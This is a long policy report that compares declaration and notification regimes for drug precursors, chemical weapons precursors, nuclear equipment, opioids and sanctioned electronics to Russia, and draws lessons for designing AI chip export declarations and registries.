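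The voluntary system can cover a chemical before diplomats have agreed to list it. In May 2024 China added 24 chemicals to those that need a letter of non-objection and asked INCB to include them in PEN Online Light, so that China could notify the importing governments. But governments can decline to take part, and a manufacturer of designer precursors won't ask its government to announce a shipment.

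The Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS) covers crimes that officials have already found or suspect. Police, customs officers and regulators have used it since 2012 to share details of seizures, thefts, suspicious shipments and illegal laboratories. By November 2024, its more than 700 active users in 130 countries and territories had reported over 4,800 incidents. An officer who finds a mislabelled drum can search for other cases involving the same company or method. American agents made a similar connection in Operation Gatekeeper when they found the same Colorado address on the papers for two chip shipments.

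The reports also show that trafficking has moved away from the listed chemicals. Users reported incidents involving 147 substances in the year to November 2024, and the convention covered only 18 of them. The other 129 include cutting agents and common solvents, so not all of them are substitutes that traffickers adopted to avoid notification.

### How much credit does notification deserve?

INCB describes PEN Online as very effective in reducing diversion from lawful international trade. INCB's reports do contain few recent cases of such diversion for several listed chemicals, including acetic anhydride and piperonal, an ecstasy precursor with many lawful uses. Traffickers have also shown interest in unlisted chemicals and domestic suppliers, as one would expect if diverting chemicals from international trade had become harder.

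But nobody can observe the same trade without pre-export notifications. When a chemical goes on Table I, governments usually introduce licences, company records and criminal penalties as well. The listed ecstasy precursors, for example, were designer chemicals with almost no lawful trade, so governments had hardly any shipments to announce. The fall in seizures of these chemicals must have had other causes, such as the threat of prosecution or stricter control of the factories.

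Seizures can also change for reasons other than advance notification. Seizures of acetic anhydride have fallen since 2018. Better controls may have contributed, but so may a smaller supply of opium, because heroin makers with less opium need less acetic anhydride. The Taliban banned opium poppy in April 2022, and Afghan opium production fell by 95 per cent the following year. Seizures also rise when police search more, and cooperation between governments and the chemical industry has changed over the same years.

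Success in one market did not reduce the supply of methamphetamine either. Seizures of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine declined between 2012 and 2022, but methamphetamine seizures were still high at the end of that period. Notification probably helped to close one source of supply, but some manufacturers switched to other precursors. Others may have found a source outside the chemical trade. In 2023 Dutch authorities seized 2 tonnes of ephedrine from Afghanistan, extracted from a wild shrub.

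A better test is possible because governments asked for notifications at different times. Morocco, Somalia and Viet Nam requested them for all listed chemicals in 2024. Researchers could compare how suspicious orders and confirmed diversion changed after each request with how they changed over the same period in countries that had not yet asked. They would need to account for the possibility that a government asked because it already had a trafficking problem.

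INCB's strongest claims are about finished drugs, such as morphine and sedatives, rather than precursors. The UN Information Service reports that diversion of lawfully made narcotic drugs is very low and that diversion of psychotropic substances has virtually stopped. It credits a separate system, in which governments submit estimates of how much of each medicine their country needs, so supporters of chip declarations cannot use the "virtually stopped" claim as evidence for advance notification. On precursors, INCB (2026) says that the wide availability of those with lawful uses has helped criminal groups to get round the controls.

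### Are chips like precursors?

Like precursors, AI chips are bought mostly by honest buyers and pass through traders and forwarders who may know little about the final user. Both trades also attract front companies with no history. In the Libyan case, officials in the buyer's country could establish within days that a permit was false. Malaysian officials could tell an American exporter that a new customer had no data centre, if they received the notice before the servers left and had someone to check.

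Chip smugglers would find it much harder to switch to an unlisted substitute. A chemist can make a new ester in a modest laboratory, but only a few foundries can make an advanced AI chip. Smugglers can still buy weaker chips, and companies can design products just below a legal limit, as Nvidia did for the Chinese market. But a limit based on computing power covers any new model above it, much as China's rule covers every ester of an acid.

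Serial numbers also make AI chips easier to trace than precursors. One drum of acetic anhydride is chemically much like another, so a notification can record the quantity but not identify the particular liquid. If police find a smuggled server in Shenzhen three years after its sale, they can use the serial number to trace the last declared holder.

The same long life makes a single notification less useful for chips. Once a lawful manufacturer has used up a precursor, the main risk of diversion is over. A server works for years and can be resold several times. An export notice would have covered Aperia's supplier in Singapore but not the 41 resales that followed. The American chemical rule comes closer to what chips would need because it requires an importer to name its next customer, but it covers only one further sale.

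Governments also have different reasons to cooperate on chips than on precursors. A country that receives precursors usually wants to keep them out of illegal laboratories at home. China has no such interest in keeping Nvidia chips from Chinese companies, so the useful replies would have to come from countries along the way, such as Malaysia. Those governments might worry about losing data-centre investment, although the November 2026 rule gives them a reason to help.

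Comparing national totals could reveal diversion more easily for chips than for drug precursors. Turning the opium that Afghanistan produced in 2023 into heroin would have required at most 67,000 litres of acetic anhydride, less than 0.01 per cent of a year's notified trade, and a loss that small would not show up in national totals. Epoch's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is about 3 per cent of the world's total, and the share missing from what passes through Malaysia and Singapore could be much larger.

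Such a comparison would need customs codes specific to AI servers. INCB asks the World Customs Organization to create a separate code for each newly listed precursor, but codes for the chemicals listed in December 2024 won't take effect until 2028. In the meantime, INCB encourages governments to add their own temporary codes.

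## What do chemical, nuclear and opioid reports show about using declared data?

Libyan officials discovered a forged permit by comparing France's notification with their own files. Declarations help stop diversion only if someone compares them with other records and acts on the results in time. Governments have tried to do this for decades with prescription opioids, nuclear plant equipment and chemicals that can be made into weapons. The US government had detailed records of opioid sales but still responded years late.

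### Chemical weapons: two declarations of one shipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows trade in chemicals that also have lawful uses. It sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses, and factories make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects declarations from the convention's 193 member states.

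OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) explains that the sending and receiving governments must both notify OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer of any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical. The exception is for samples of 5 milligrams or less of the toxin saxitoxin for medical use, which need notice only by the time of transfer. Both governments must also declare the transfer after the end of the year, so one shipment leaves up to four records, two made before it and two after. The drug-precursor convention, by contrast, does not require confirmation that a shipment arrived.

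The Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance notification and annual report of all exports and imports* requires American companies to tell BIS about these shipments so that the government can notify the OPCW. BIS, which is also responsible for AI chip controls, therefore already runs an advance-notice system for individual transactions, though a very small one.

Seventeen countries declared 29 Schedule 1 transfers for 2023, according to OPCW (2025). The sending and receiving countries had both notified and declared 28 of them, and only the receiving country had reported the other. False alarms sometimes occur because governments cancel or postpone a transfer after giving notice and forget to tell OPCW, whose staff then have to ask whether the chemical was sent.

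For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, each government instead adds up a year's trade in each chemical with each partner country and declares the totals within 90 days of the end of the year. OPCW staff compare the exporter's total with the importer's. They record a mismatch if the two differ by more than a threshold, which ranges from 1 kilogram for the most sensitive Schedule 2 chemical to 30 tonnes for Schedule 3.

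In the declarations for 2023, OPCW found that the totals didn't match for 567 of the 807 transfers above the thresholds, or 70 per cent. The mismatches involved 89 countries. The rate was almost the same for 2019, when 581 of 817 transfers failed to match, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

### Why honest declarations don't match

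OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) explains the usual causes with invented examples. In the four below, neither country is hiding anything:

| Cause | What the countries do | Exporter's total against importer's |
|---|---|---|
| Different rules for mixtures | The exporter counts mixtures with more than 10 per cent of the chemical, the importer only those with more than 30 per cent | 25.8 tonnes against 21 |
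| Thresholds applied to each company | Both countries leave out companies that trade small amounts | 1.2 tonnes against 2.6 |
| Wrong chemical | The exporter files 20 tonnes under the wrong chemical | 55 tonnes against 20 |
| Mixture with its own code | The exporter files one entry for the mixture, the importer one for each ingredient | 58 tonnes against nothing; nothing against 22.6 and 35.4 |

The last example produces three mismatches from a single trade, even though the importer's two amounts add up to exactly 58 tonnes.

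Such differences are common because national reporting rules vary. The United Kingdom, for example, has no minimum threshold for declaring Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). British totals may therefore include small shipments that a trading partner does not require companies to report.

Simple mistakes are another frequent cause of mismatches. A clerk may enter litres as kilograms, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because some countries use a comma as the decimal mark. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January also creates two mismatches, because the exporter and importer count it in different years.

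Shipping routes also cause mismatches between declarations. An exporter may name a transit country as the destination, so that country has no import to declare and the real importer's declaration has no matching export. Goods can also enter a free port without the government knowing. The same errors could easily occur with AI servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia.

In 2008, OPCW members agreed on guidelines for declaring imports and exports. According to the WTO, one purpose of such guidance is to reduce mismatches. Fifteen years later, about 70 per cent of the larger declared totals still did not match.

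### How governments resolve a mismatch

OPCW staff send each government a letter listing its mismatches. One line might show that country X declared an export of 20 tonnes to country Y, while Y declared an import of 100 tonnes. Another might show that country Z declared an export of 40 tonnes to Y, while Y declared no import from Z.

Officials in country Y first check the letter against their own declaration and look for patterns. Suppose they also declared importing 40 tonnes from a country that reported no such export. The two mismatches may then come from the same cargo, with the wrong country on one form. If they find no explanation, OPCW advises them to check customs and licensing records, go back to the companies and then consult the other government. Finally, they report the result and correct their declaration if necessary.

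Secrecy slows this down because some countries' laws prevent officials from showing another government a company's trade data. OPCW therefore gives each mismatch a code that officials can use without naming the countries. It also sent mismatch notices to 44 countries through its secure exchange system in 2025, according to OPCW (2026). Some governments that can't share a company's records ask the company to contact its trading partner instead.

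A mismatch can be closed without a full explanation. In the wrong-chemical example, correcting the 20-tonne error leaves the exporter declaring 35 tonnes and the importer 20. OPCW no longer counts the remaining 15-tonne difference as a mismatch because it is below the 30-tonne threshold. Governments can also reply that they have checked their figures and found no error, which leaves the two declarations in disagreement.

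The OPCW does not report how many of the 567 mismatches governments resolved, or whether any turned out to be diversion. If five of them were, an official who opened the cases in random order would have to examine about 95, on average, to find the first. The shipments could also be more than a year old before the official saw the data, because a government could declare a shipment from January 2023 as late as the end of March 2024.

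Advance notice may not be the reason for the better Schedule 1 results. Twenty-nine transfers are much easier to track than hundreds of national totals, and governments closely control the laboratories that handle these chemicals. But matching each shipment separately removes several causes of error. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can still be matched, and the method doesn't rely on totals that could leave out small companies.

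The main lesson for AI chips is that governments should match individual shipments rather than yearly totals. For example, the $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese server records doesn't show which delivery an investigator should examine.

A few countries have not joined the convention, so trade with them has no second declaration to match. Members may not send them Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, apart from some weak mixtures and consumer products that contain Schedule 2 chemicals. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the buyer must sign a certificate promising not to re-export or resell them, and the buyer's government must certify that they will be used only for permitted purposes. These certificates give the exporter a promise but no later record of what happened to the goods. Seven members declared Schedule 3 exports to three non-members in 2023.

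### Nuclear equipment: does the purchase fit the buyer?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries don't divert material to weapons. Its inspectors used to concentrate on the material and sites that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency's governing board approved the model text in 1997.

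Countries that adopt the protocol must report exports of specialised nuclear equipment and certain materials, such as centrifuge parts, heavy water and very pure graphite. The list takes up 42 pages of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. In Latvia's version, printed in the official gazette Latvijas Vēstnesis, the government must report for each export:

- what the item is and how many the exporter sent;
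- where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use it;
- the actual or expected date of export.

Governments send these reports every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm what the exporting country reported. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) explains that the information is meant to help the agency judge whether a country's declarations are consistent and complete. The US government has separate forms for export reports and import confirmations.

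Suppose country A reports selling centrifuge parts to a factory in country B. Centrifuges enrich uranium, so inspectors look for an enrichment plant among the sites B has declared. If they find none, they can ask B to confirm the import. If B denies it, either one government is wrong or the parts went somewhere else. If B confirms it, inspectors can ask what the parts are for and request a visit to the site. Inspectors could therefore find a problem even when the exporter's and importer's records agree, because the purchase doesn't fit anything B says it has.

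This method saves governments and inspectors work because it doesn't require every importer to file a report. However, inspectors must already have a reason to question an importer, and if the exporter never reports the sale, they may not know to ask.

Inspectors therefore combine the reports with satellite images, trade statistics, scientific publications and information about attempted purchases. The IAEA set up a unit to study nuclear trade in 2004, after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Some companies, with their governments' approval, have told the agency about suspicious enquiries from buyers. Such enquiries can reveal a nuclear programme even if the company refuses to sell and there is no export to report.

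The IAEA keeps countries' export reports confidential, and there appears to be no public case of one exposing a hidden nuclear site. The reports may have helped in cases that the agency hasn't described, or discouraged some purchases, but outsiders can't tell.

An export report might not have revealed that the Khan network was sending centrifuge parts to Libya. In October 2003, American and British intelligence helped to stop a ship carrying the parts there. A Malaysian company had made them for a customer in Dubai and said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had not signed an Additional Protocol at the time, so it had no duty to report the export. Even if it had signed one, an official who believed the company would not have recognised the parts as nuclear equipment, and any report would have named Dubai as the destination, not Libya.

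A declaration of AI chips would be more useful if officials could compare a purchase with its buyer in the same way. To do this for Company-1 in the Supermicro case, they would have needed electricity, property or construction records as well as a report of the sale.

### Opioids: complete records, late action

The US government has far more detailed data on opioids than OPCW has on most chemicals. Drug manufacturers and distributors report their transactions to a DEA database, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). The reports cover opioids such as oxycodone and hydrocodone and give the product, quantity, date and buyer. Every pharmacy that buys these drugs has a DEA registration number, so an analyst can add up its purchases from all its suppliers.

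The public learned the scale of the trade in 2019, after The Washington Post and a West Virginia newspaper company won access to the data in court. The Post counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 36 a year for every person in the country. Annual sales rose from 8.4 billion pills to 12.6 billion over that period.

Some of the local figures should have been easy to notice. In 2018, a US House committee reported that distributors had sent 20.8 million opioid pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, between 2006 and 2016. That was roughly 650 pills a year for each of the town's 2,900 or so residents. Some customers came from outside the town, and ARCOS doesn't record who customers were or whether they had a medical need, so the figures alone couldn't prove a crime. But they gave investigators a good reason to visit.

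DEA already had this information. A company that filed quarterly could report a sale made on 1 January as late as 15 April, but that delay of three and a half months can't explain why shipments to the same pharmacies stayed high for years.

One reason is that DEA mostly used ARCOS to support investigations it had already opened. In 2020, GAO found that the agency did little analysis to look for suspicious patterns before anyone complained, and recommended that it use algorithms more. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the agency had been slow to respond to the opioid crisis and had not fully used its enforcement powers.

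The inspector general also found that DEA had raised the national production limit for oxycodone by more than 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013. A growing total therefore looked normal when officials compared it with the rising limit. Romania's estimate of its ephedrine needs had similarly grown to include a criminal group's orders.

### Why suspicious orders went unreported

Distributors had another duty that should have provided an earlier warning. Since the 1970s, they have had to run a system for detecting suspicious orders and tell DEA when they find one. Under the regulation, suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart sharply from a customer's normal pattern.

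This left the decision with companies that earned money from the sale. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's decision to revoke the registration of the distributor Masters Pharmaceutical. The company's computer system held orders that looked unusual, but its staff released many of them without properly investigating or reporting them. Sometimes they reduced or deleted an order so that it no longer stood out.

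Reports that companies did file often went to the DEA's local offices and stayed there. The inspector general found that the agency's national database of suspicious orders contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors.

Each distributor also saw only its own sales. If a pharmacy bought 10,000 pills a month from each of four companies, none of them would know that the total was 40,000. ARCOS contained the total, but until 2018 DEA didn't routinely give distributors information about a pharmacy's other suppliers. AI chip sellers face the same problem when a front company buys servers from several of them.

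ARCOS shows that a government needs to decide in advance who will examine the declarations, what will trigger an investigation and when the examiners can stop a sale. DEA already had enough data to identify the pharmacies with extreme orders, so more data would not have solved the problem. The delay in searching the export filings in Operation Gatekeeper was a smaller example of the same problem.

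Since October 2018, Congress has required the DEA to tell opioid distributors how many other companies supply a pharmacy and how much they sell it in total, and to keep suspicious order reports in a central database. The three largest distributors went further in a 2022 settlement worth up to $21 billion, agreeing to an independent clearinghouse that combines their sales data. A distributor can use it to see when a customer placing a modest order is buying much more elsewhere, and can then refuse to ship.

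## Have customs records exposed the diversion of electronics to Russia?

Western investigators tracing electronics sent to Russia relied largely on Russian customs records, whereas the DEA collected its own data on opioid sales. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan, Taiwan and other allies restricted exports of electronics with military uses, but Ukraine kept finding Western chips in Russian weapons. Journalists, non-profits and economists used these records to identify many of the companies that had sent such goods.

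### Shipment records and mirror statistics

A transaction-level record is the customs entry for a single shipment. For imports into Russia, these records listed the sender, recipient, manufacturer, customs code, country of origin and value. Investigators got them through unofficial channels or from companies that sell trade data. Buying the goods was legal in Russia, so importers presumably had little reason to lie to customs about them.

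With such an entry, an investigator can name both the Moscow company that received a batch of chips and the Hong Kong company that sent it, though the sender may only be a freight forwarder. Nordsint's *Gone fishing* (2026), an investigation of Chinese drone parts, notes that customs databases typically list the logistics company rather than the manufacturer or retailer behind the sale.

Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports of the same goods. They are usually monthly or yearly totals and don't include company names. Suppose Austria records $10 million of machine exports to Armenia, but Armenia records only $4 million of machine imports from Austria. The missing $6 million of machines may have stayed in Russia on the way. Such totals often disagree for innocent reasons, as the OPCW's mismatches show, so analysts also need to know the usual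 gap. If it was $1 million before the war, only the other $5 million needs a new explanation.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, applied this method to EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. They compared the gaps before and after the sanctions, and between sanctioned and other goods. Exports to the three countries had risen sharply, and about half the abnormal trade never appeared in the destination's import records. The missing trade was 30 to 50 per cent greater for product groups under EU sanctions.

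After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, the missing trade in those goods declined somewhat compared with other goods. However, the route was fairly small. The extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries, including those that went missing in transit, equalled only about 10 per cent of the fall in direct exports to Russia.

### A list of fifty codes

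The United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom together drew up the common high-priority list, which gives six-digit customs codes for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons programmes. BIS published 38 codes in July 2023, and its *Common High Priority Items List* (2024) contains 50. The top tier consists of four codes for integrated circuits, including processors and memory chips. Lower tiers include capacitors, ball bearings and machine tools. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2023) links the goods to particular weapons, such as the Kalibr cruise missile and the Orlan-10 drone.

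A short list of 50 codes made the customs data manageable, because an analyst could use it to filter hundreds of thousands of entries and could apply the same codes to exports from Hong Kong, Malaysia or India. The codes are broad, but that mattered little for Russia because the allies restricted even cheap, ordinary chips. An entry with one of these codes and a Western manufacturer was already a good reason to investigate.

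The list includes the codes under which traders usually declare AI chips and servers. But the same filter would work badly for China, which lawfully imports huge numbers of ordinary processors under those codes.

### What the shipment records revealed

In *Beneath the Harbor*, a report for a group that campaigns for freedom in Hong Kong, Bickett (2024) analysed Russian records collected by C4ADS. Hong Kong companies sent Russian buyers $1.973 billion of goods between August and December 2023, ranging from headphones to tankers. Goods under eleven high-priority codes made up $750 million of that total, in 74,318 shipments averaging about $10,000 each.

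Bickett then narrowed his analysis to goods that arrived in December under those 11 codes, came from Hong Kong companies and had a listed manufacturer in the United States, the EU or an allied Asian democracy. He found 6,489 cargoes worth $63.7 million, from 206 companies. In the Reuters article *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*, Pomfret and Martina attributed the full total of nearly $2 billion to "over 200" firms. Bickett's count of 206 covers only the December sample, so the number of firms behind the full total is probably higher.

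One of the 206 was Piraclinos, whose website advertised charcoal and fertiliser. In December 2023 it sent more than $2.5 million worth of integrated circuits and other listed goods to VMK, a Russian company that the United States had sanctioned in September. Bickett found no shipments from Piraclinos to Russia under the codes for charcoal or fertiliser in 2022 or 2023. A seller that checked only the company's name against a sanctions list could have missed this.

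Pomfret and Martina also found $17.6 million worth of Nvidia products in the records of shipments from Hong Kong companies over the same five months, including two shipments worth a combined $2.8 million to a Moscow firm called Lotos. Some consignments contained Jetson TX2 modules, small computers that can run AI inside a drone, so the total isn't a measure of data-centre chip shipments. The Azerbaijani news agency Report says in *Yle* (2026) that the Finnish broadcaster Yle has since traced more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products bought by Russian companies after the invasion. Over 300 companies took part in the deliveries, and the United States or the EU later sanctioned almost 80 of them.

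The New York Times analyzed nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted electronics since mid-2021. It found that more than 6,000 companies had sent Russia nearly $4 billion of restricted chips since the invasion, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia imports US chips crucial for weapons production*. In the last three months of 2023, Russia imported almost as many critical chips as in the same months of 2021.

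The sanctions still reduced trade in many other goods. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs entries up to December 2023 to compare sanctioned imports, such as a particular product from a particular country, with unsanctioned ones. The sanctioned imports fell by 62 per cent relative to the others. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey rose by almost 150 per cent. According to the country-of-origin field, nearly all of this increase consisted of goods made elsewhere, particularly in the sanctioning countries.

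After this rerouting, total imports of sanctioned products were still down by 27 per cent, but Egorov and colleagues found no fall in imports of critical weapons components. This fits the New York Times result and suggests that Russia rerouted the goods it needed most.

### When the official figures were wrong

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers "common high priority" goods. Because the available Russian entries were incomplete after 2023, it uses mirror statistics, which add up the exports to Russia that other countries reported. By this measure, Russia's imports of the listed goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period, and China supplied about 75 per cent of what remained. The United Arab Emirates, a known transit point, reported no product-level figures.

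In October 2026 the same research group, at the Kyiv School of Economics, compared official figures with individual import transactions in KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026). Hong Kong's recorded exports of listed goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but the comparison suggested that the actual volume may have roughly doubled. The estimated gap was $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for China, compared with less than $1 billion for the countries that had imposed the controls. The estimates suggest that Russia's imports of listed goods matched or exceeded pre-war levels in 2023 before declining in 2024.

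Hong Kong's export figures made the route appear to be closing when it was growing. Risinger and colleagues had warned that trade figures could mislead in this way, because pressure from the sanctioning countries gives other governments a reason to obscure their trade with Russia.

Price changes make the totals harder to interpret. Export-controlled Chinese goods became 87 per cent more expensive for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sent elsewhere, according to a Bank of Finland study reported by The Moscow Times (2025). A Russian buyer who spends the same amount as before therefore gets about 53 per cent as many goods (1 ÷ 1.87), so the controls can hurt Russia even if the dollar value of its imports doesn't fall.

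Russia's customs data for 2025 contain no shipments in about 180 categories that they used to cover, including integrated circuits and computer equipment, according to *Covering their trail* by The Insider, a Russian investigative news site. Companies that imported only chips have disappeared from the data, although tax records suggest that they are still trading. Their imports have not reappeared under other codes, as they would have if the companies had disguised the chips as something else. The Insider concludes that customs officials no longer save these entries in the central database, to protect suppliers from sanctions.

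Foreign electronics still reach Russia. A Russian drone shot down over the Kyiv region in August 2026 contained seven foreign components made that year, according to a Ukrainian official cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *Presidential commissioner*.

### Sanctions, warnings and new companies

Western governments sanctioned many of the senders and recipients. BIS also warned American microelectronics distributors by letter that some of their foreign customers were sending listed goods to Russia (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A distributor that received such a letter could stop supplying the customer without waiting for a government to prove a case.

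But suppliers could replace a sanctioned company faster than governments could sanction it. Bickett writes that an American investigation takes months or years, while setting up a Hong Kong company takes days. In a case involving Iran, the owner of a sanctioned Hong Kong firm dissolved it and resumed business under another name. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) examined 55 Hong Kong companies that exported sanctioned goods worth at least $55 million to Russia between 2024 and February 2025. Governments had sanctioned fewer than a third of them, and few of the companies founded in 2023 and 2024.

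Addresses may be a better clue to diversion than company names. In September 2026 the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO published a study of about 1,800 foreign suppliers of microelectronics. It found at least 45 companies in a single Hong Kong office, of which 14 were under sanctions or export controls and 31 were not, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg (*Китайска компания за „умни секс играчки“ е доставяла микроелектроника на Русия*). NAKO wants the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom to share a list of high-risk addresses. It acknowledges that a shared address doesn't prove the tenants work together, and many honest small companies use the same registration agents.

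Hong Kong's government offered little help, because it enforces only United Nations sanctions. Pressure on banks worked faster in India. Russia's imports from India of one tier of listed goods, which includes navigation equipment and digital cameras, reached $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly written to India's banking association in July with a veiled threat against banks that financed such trade. By September the monthly total had fallen to $7 million, according to Risinger and colleagues.

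### How much did the data contribute?

Shipments of high-priority goods to Russia through Hong Kong fell by 28 per cent between January and May 2024, and those through mainland China fell by 19 per cent, a US Commerce Department official told Pomfret and Martina. The official attributed the declines to several causes, including aggressive enforcement and talks with companies whose products kept turning up on the battlefield.

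Outsiders can't check these figures because the official spoke anonymously and declined to release the full data, to protect the department's access to its source on Russian imports. It is unclear from the Reuters article whether the comparison is with the same months of 2023 or between January and May 2024. KSE Institute later estimated a decline in 2024, which supports the direction of the change but not its size.

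The import records probably contributed to the fall, because BIS needed to know which foreign customers were supplying Russia before it could warn their distributors. But in December 2023, just before the period began, the United States also gained the power to sanction foreign banks over this trade. Chupilkin and colleagues found much less rerouting in products whose buyers usually depend on bank finance, which suggests that banks matter. Banks that feared sanctions might have refused to handle payments for suppliers that investigators had not found in the records.

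None of these studies separates the effect of the data from the effect of the threats. A fairer test would compare the sales of foreign customers named in BIS letters with those of similar customers that BIS had not yet named.

Not every case started with customs data. An American maker of tiny displays became suspicious as orders from Maxim Marchenko, a Russian living in Hong Kong, kept growing. It questioned him about the end user and then contacted law enforcement. Marchenko pleaded guilty to smuggling and money laundering, and in July 2024 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

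### Is there a similar Chinese record?

The equivalent record for smuggled AI chips would be a Chinese import entry naming the company that received the servers. No such record has become public, although a data vendor or an intelligence agency might have one. China's customs administration publishes only monthly totals by product and trading partner, which don't identify buyers.

The totals suggest that the Chinese government holds more detailed entries. China recorded more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded as exports to China, so at least some importers seem to be declaring servers to Chinese customs. In the "lost in transit" trade, by contrast, exporters recorded goods that never appeared in the destination's records.

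China has little reason to share those entries, and outsiders couldn't simply trust them if it did. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China’s Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) accuses China of knowingly misreporting the origin of sanctioned oil in its customs data. Russia's missing entries also show that a government can cut off access to such records once investigators start using them.

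The evidence would therefore have to come mainly from the countries that AI chips pass through on their way to China. Hong Kong's figures for Russia show that relying on a transit point's own export records is risky. Malaysian export records would also need an independent check, which could be done against the manufacturer's list of servers sold to Malaysian buyers.

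## What should an AI chip declaration contain, and who should check it?

Malaysian officials can check export records against a manufacturer's list of servers only if someone is required to give them the list. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, includes a draft US regulation that would create such a duty, but to report to BIS rather than to Malaysia. Companies would have to tell BIS when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location within three months, if the change involved a foreign company or a foreign address.

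### From a notice to a registry

Under the draft, the owner before the transfer sends BIS the purchase order, if there is one, and a spreadsheet with a row for each item. Each row lists the item's serial number, product name and export-control classification, and whether it has been lost. It also gives contact details for the new owner and for whoever owns or runs the building, and the dates when the transaction should begin and end. The monthly reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 have no serial numbers, so they show how many machines there are without identifying each one, but they do name each party's ultimate parent, which the draft leaves out.

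The draft covers more than exports. A company would have to report moving enough servers between two of its own buildings in Malaysia, or sending them away for a test. It would not have to report a loan or lease that left the servers in place, because neither counts as a change of owner. A front company could therefore lease a full data hall to someone else for years while BIS still listed the front company as the holder.

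Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, examined a registry that would start earlier, with manufacturers registering each chip and later holders reporting transfers. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market, so the government could begin with two or three companies. Tracking the chips abroad looked much harder. Before the 2024 election, the group argued that the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves, and would have to expand the foreign direct product rule drastically to do so. BIS has since imposed a limited version of this requirement. Foreign sellers must file the monthly reports if they want to use the exemption for American-owned buyers.

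Other proposals focus on data centres. Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked BIS to register every large group of advanced chips in the United States. A month earlier, BIS had proposed quarterly reports from American organisations that planned to acquire a large computing cluster, including through their foreign branches, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024). The proposal relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Such reports show where chips ended up but not how they got there, and a Malaysian-owned data centre would not have to file one.

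Some researchers want chip records for reasons unrelated to smuggling. *OHGOOD* describes a separate organisation that would keep a register of chip owners to show who could train very capable AI systems. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, for inspectors to examine later. A country could cheat by training on chips that the inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit also proposes monitoring the supply chain. Such an agreement would need a fuller register than export controls do, because it would have to include chips that never leave the country of their first buyer.

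### Before shipment or afterwards?

The draft regulation requires a report by the end of the month after the transfer. A report on a 1 December transfer would be due by 31 January, 61 days later. The main text of the CNAS paper sets a stricter deadline, "within a month". If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, a report on the draft regulation's timetable would have arrived after the servers were gone.

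The argument for a later report is accuracy, because by then the seller knows what it shipped, when and to whom. Advance notices go out of date when a customer cancels or a flight changes, and similar changes cause false alarms at the OPCW.

Waiting also costs money. If a 15-day notice delayed 1,000 servers worth $250 million, and the seller paid 8 per cent interest a year, the delay would cost

$250 million × 0.08 × 15/365 ≈ $820,000

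or about 0.3 per cent of the price. A seller could avoid most of this by giving notice while the factory was still building the servers. But the finished machines' serial numbers might not exist yet, so the notice would have to come in two parts: the buyer, destination and quantity first, and the serial numbers at dispatch.

The DEA's two-filing system for chemicals, which waives the waiting period for regular customers, would also suit chips. The first filing gives officials a chance to stop a sale to a front company, and the second corrects any details that changed on the way.

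### How small an order should count?

A threshold of 100 items is higher than it looks because classification 4A090 covers whole servers, and 100 eight-chip servers cost about $25 million. The classification can also cover a single-chip board, so 100 boards would count the same as 100 servers with eight times as many chips. Setting the threshold in total processing performance (TPP) would avoid this inconsistency.

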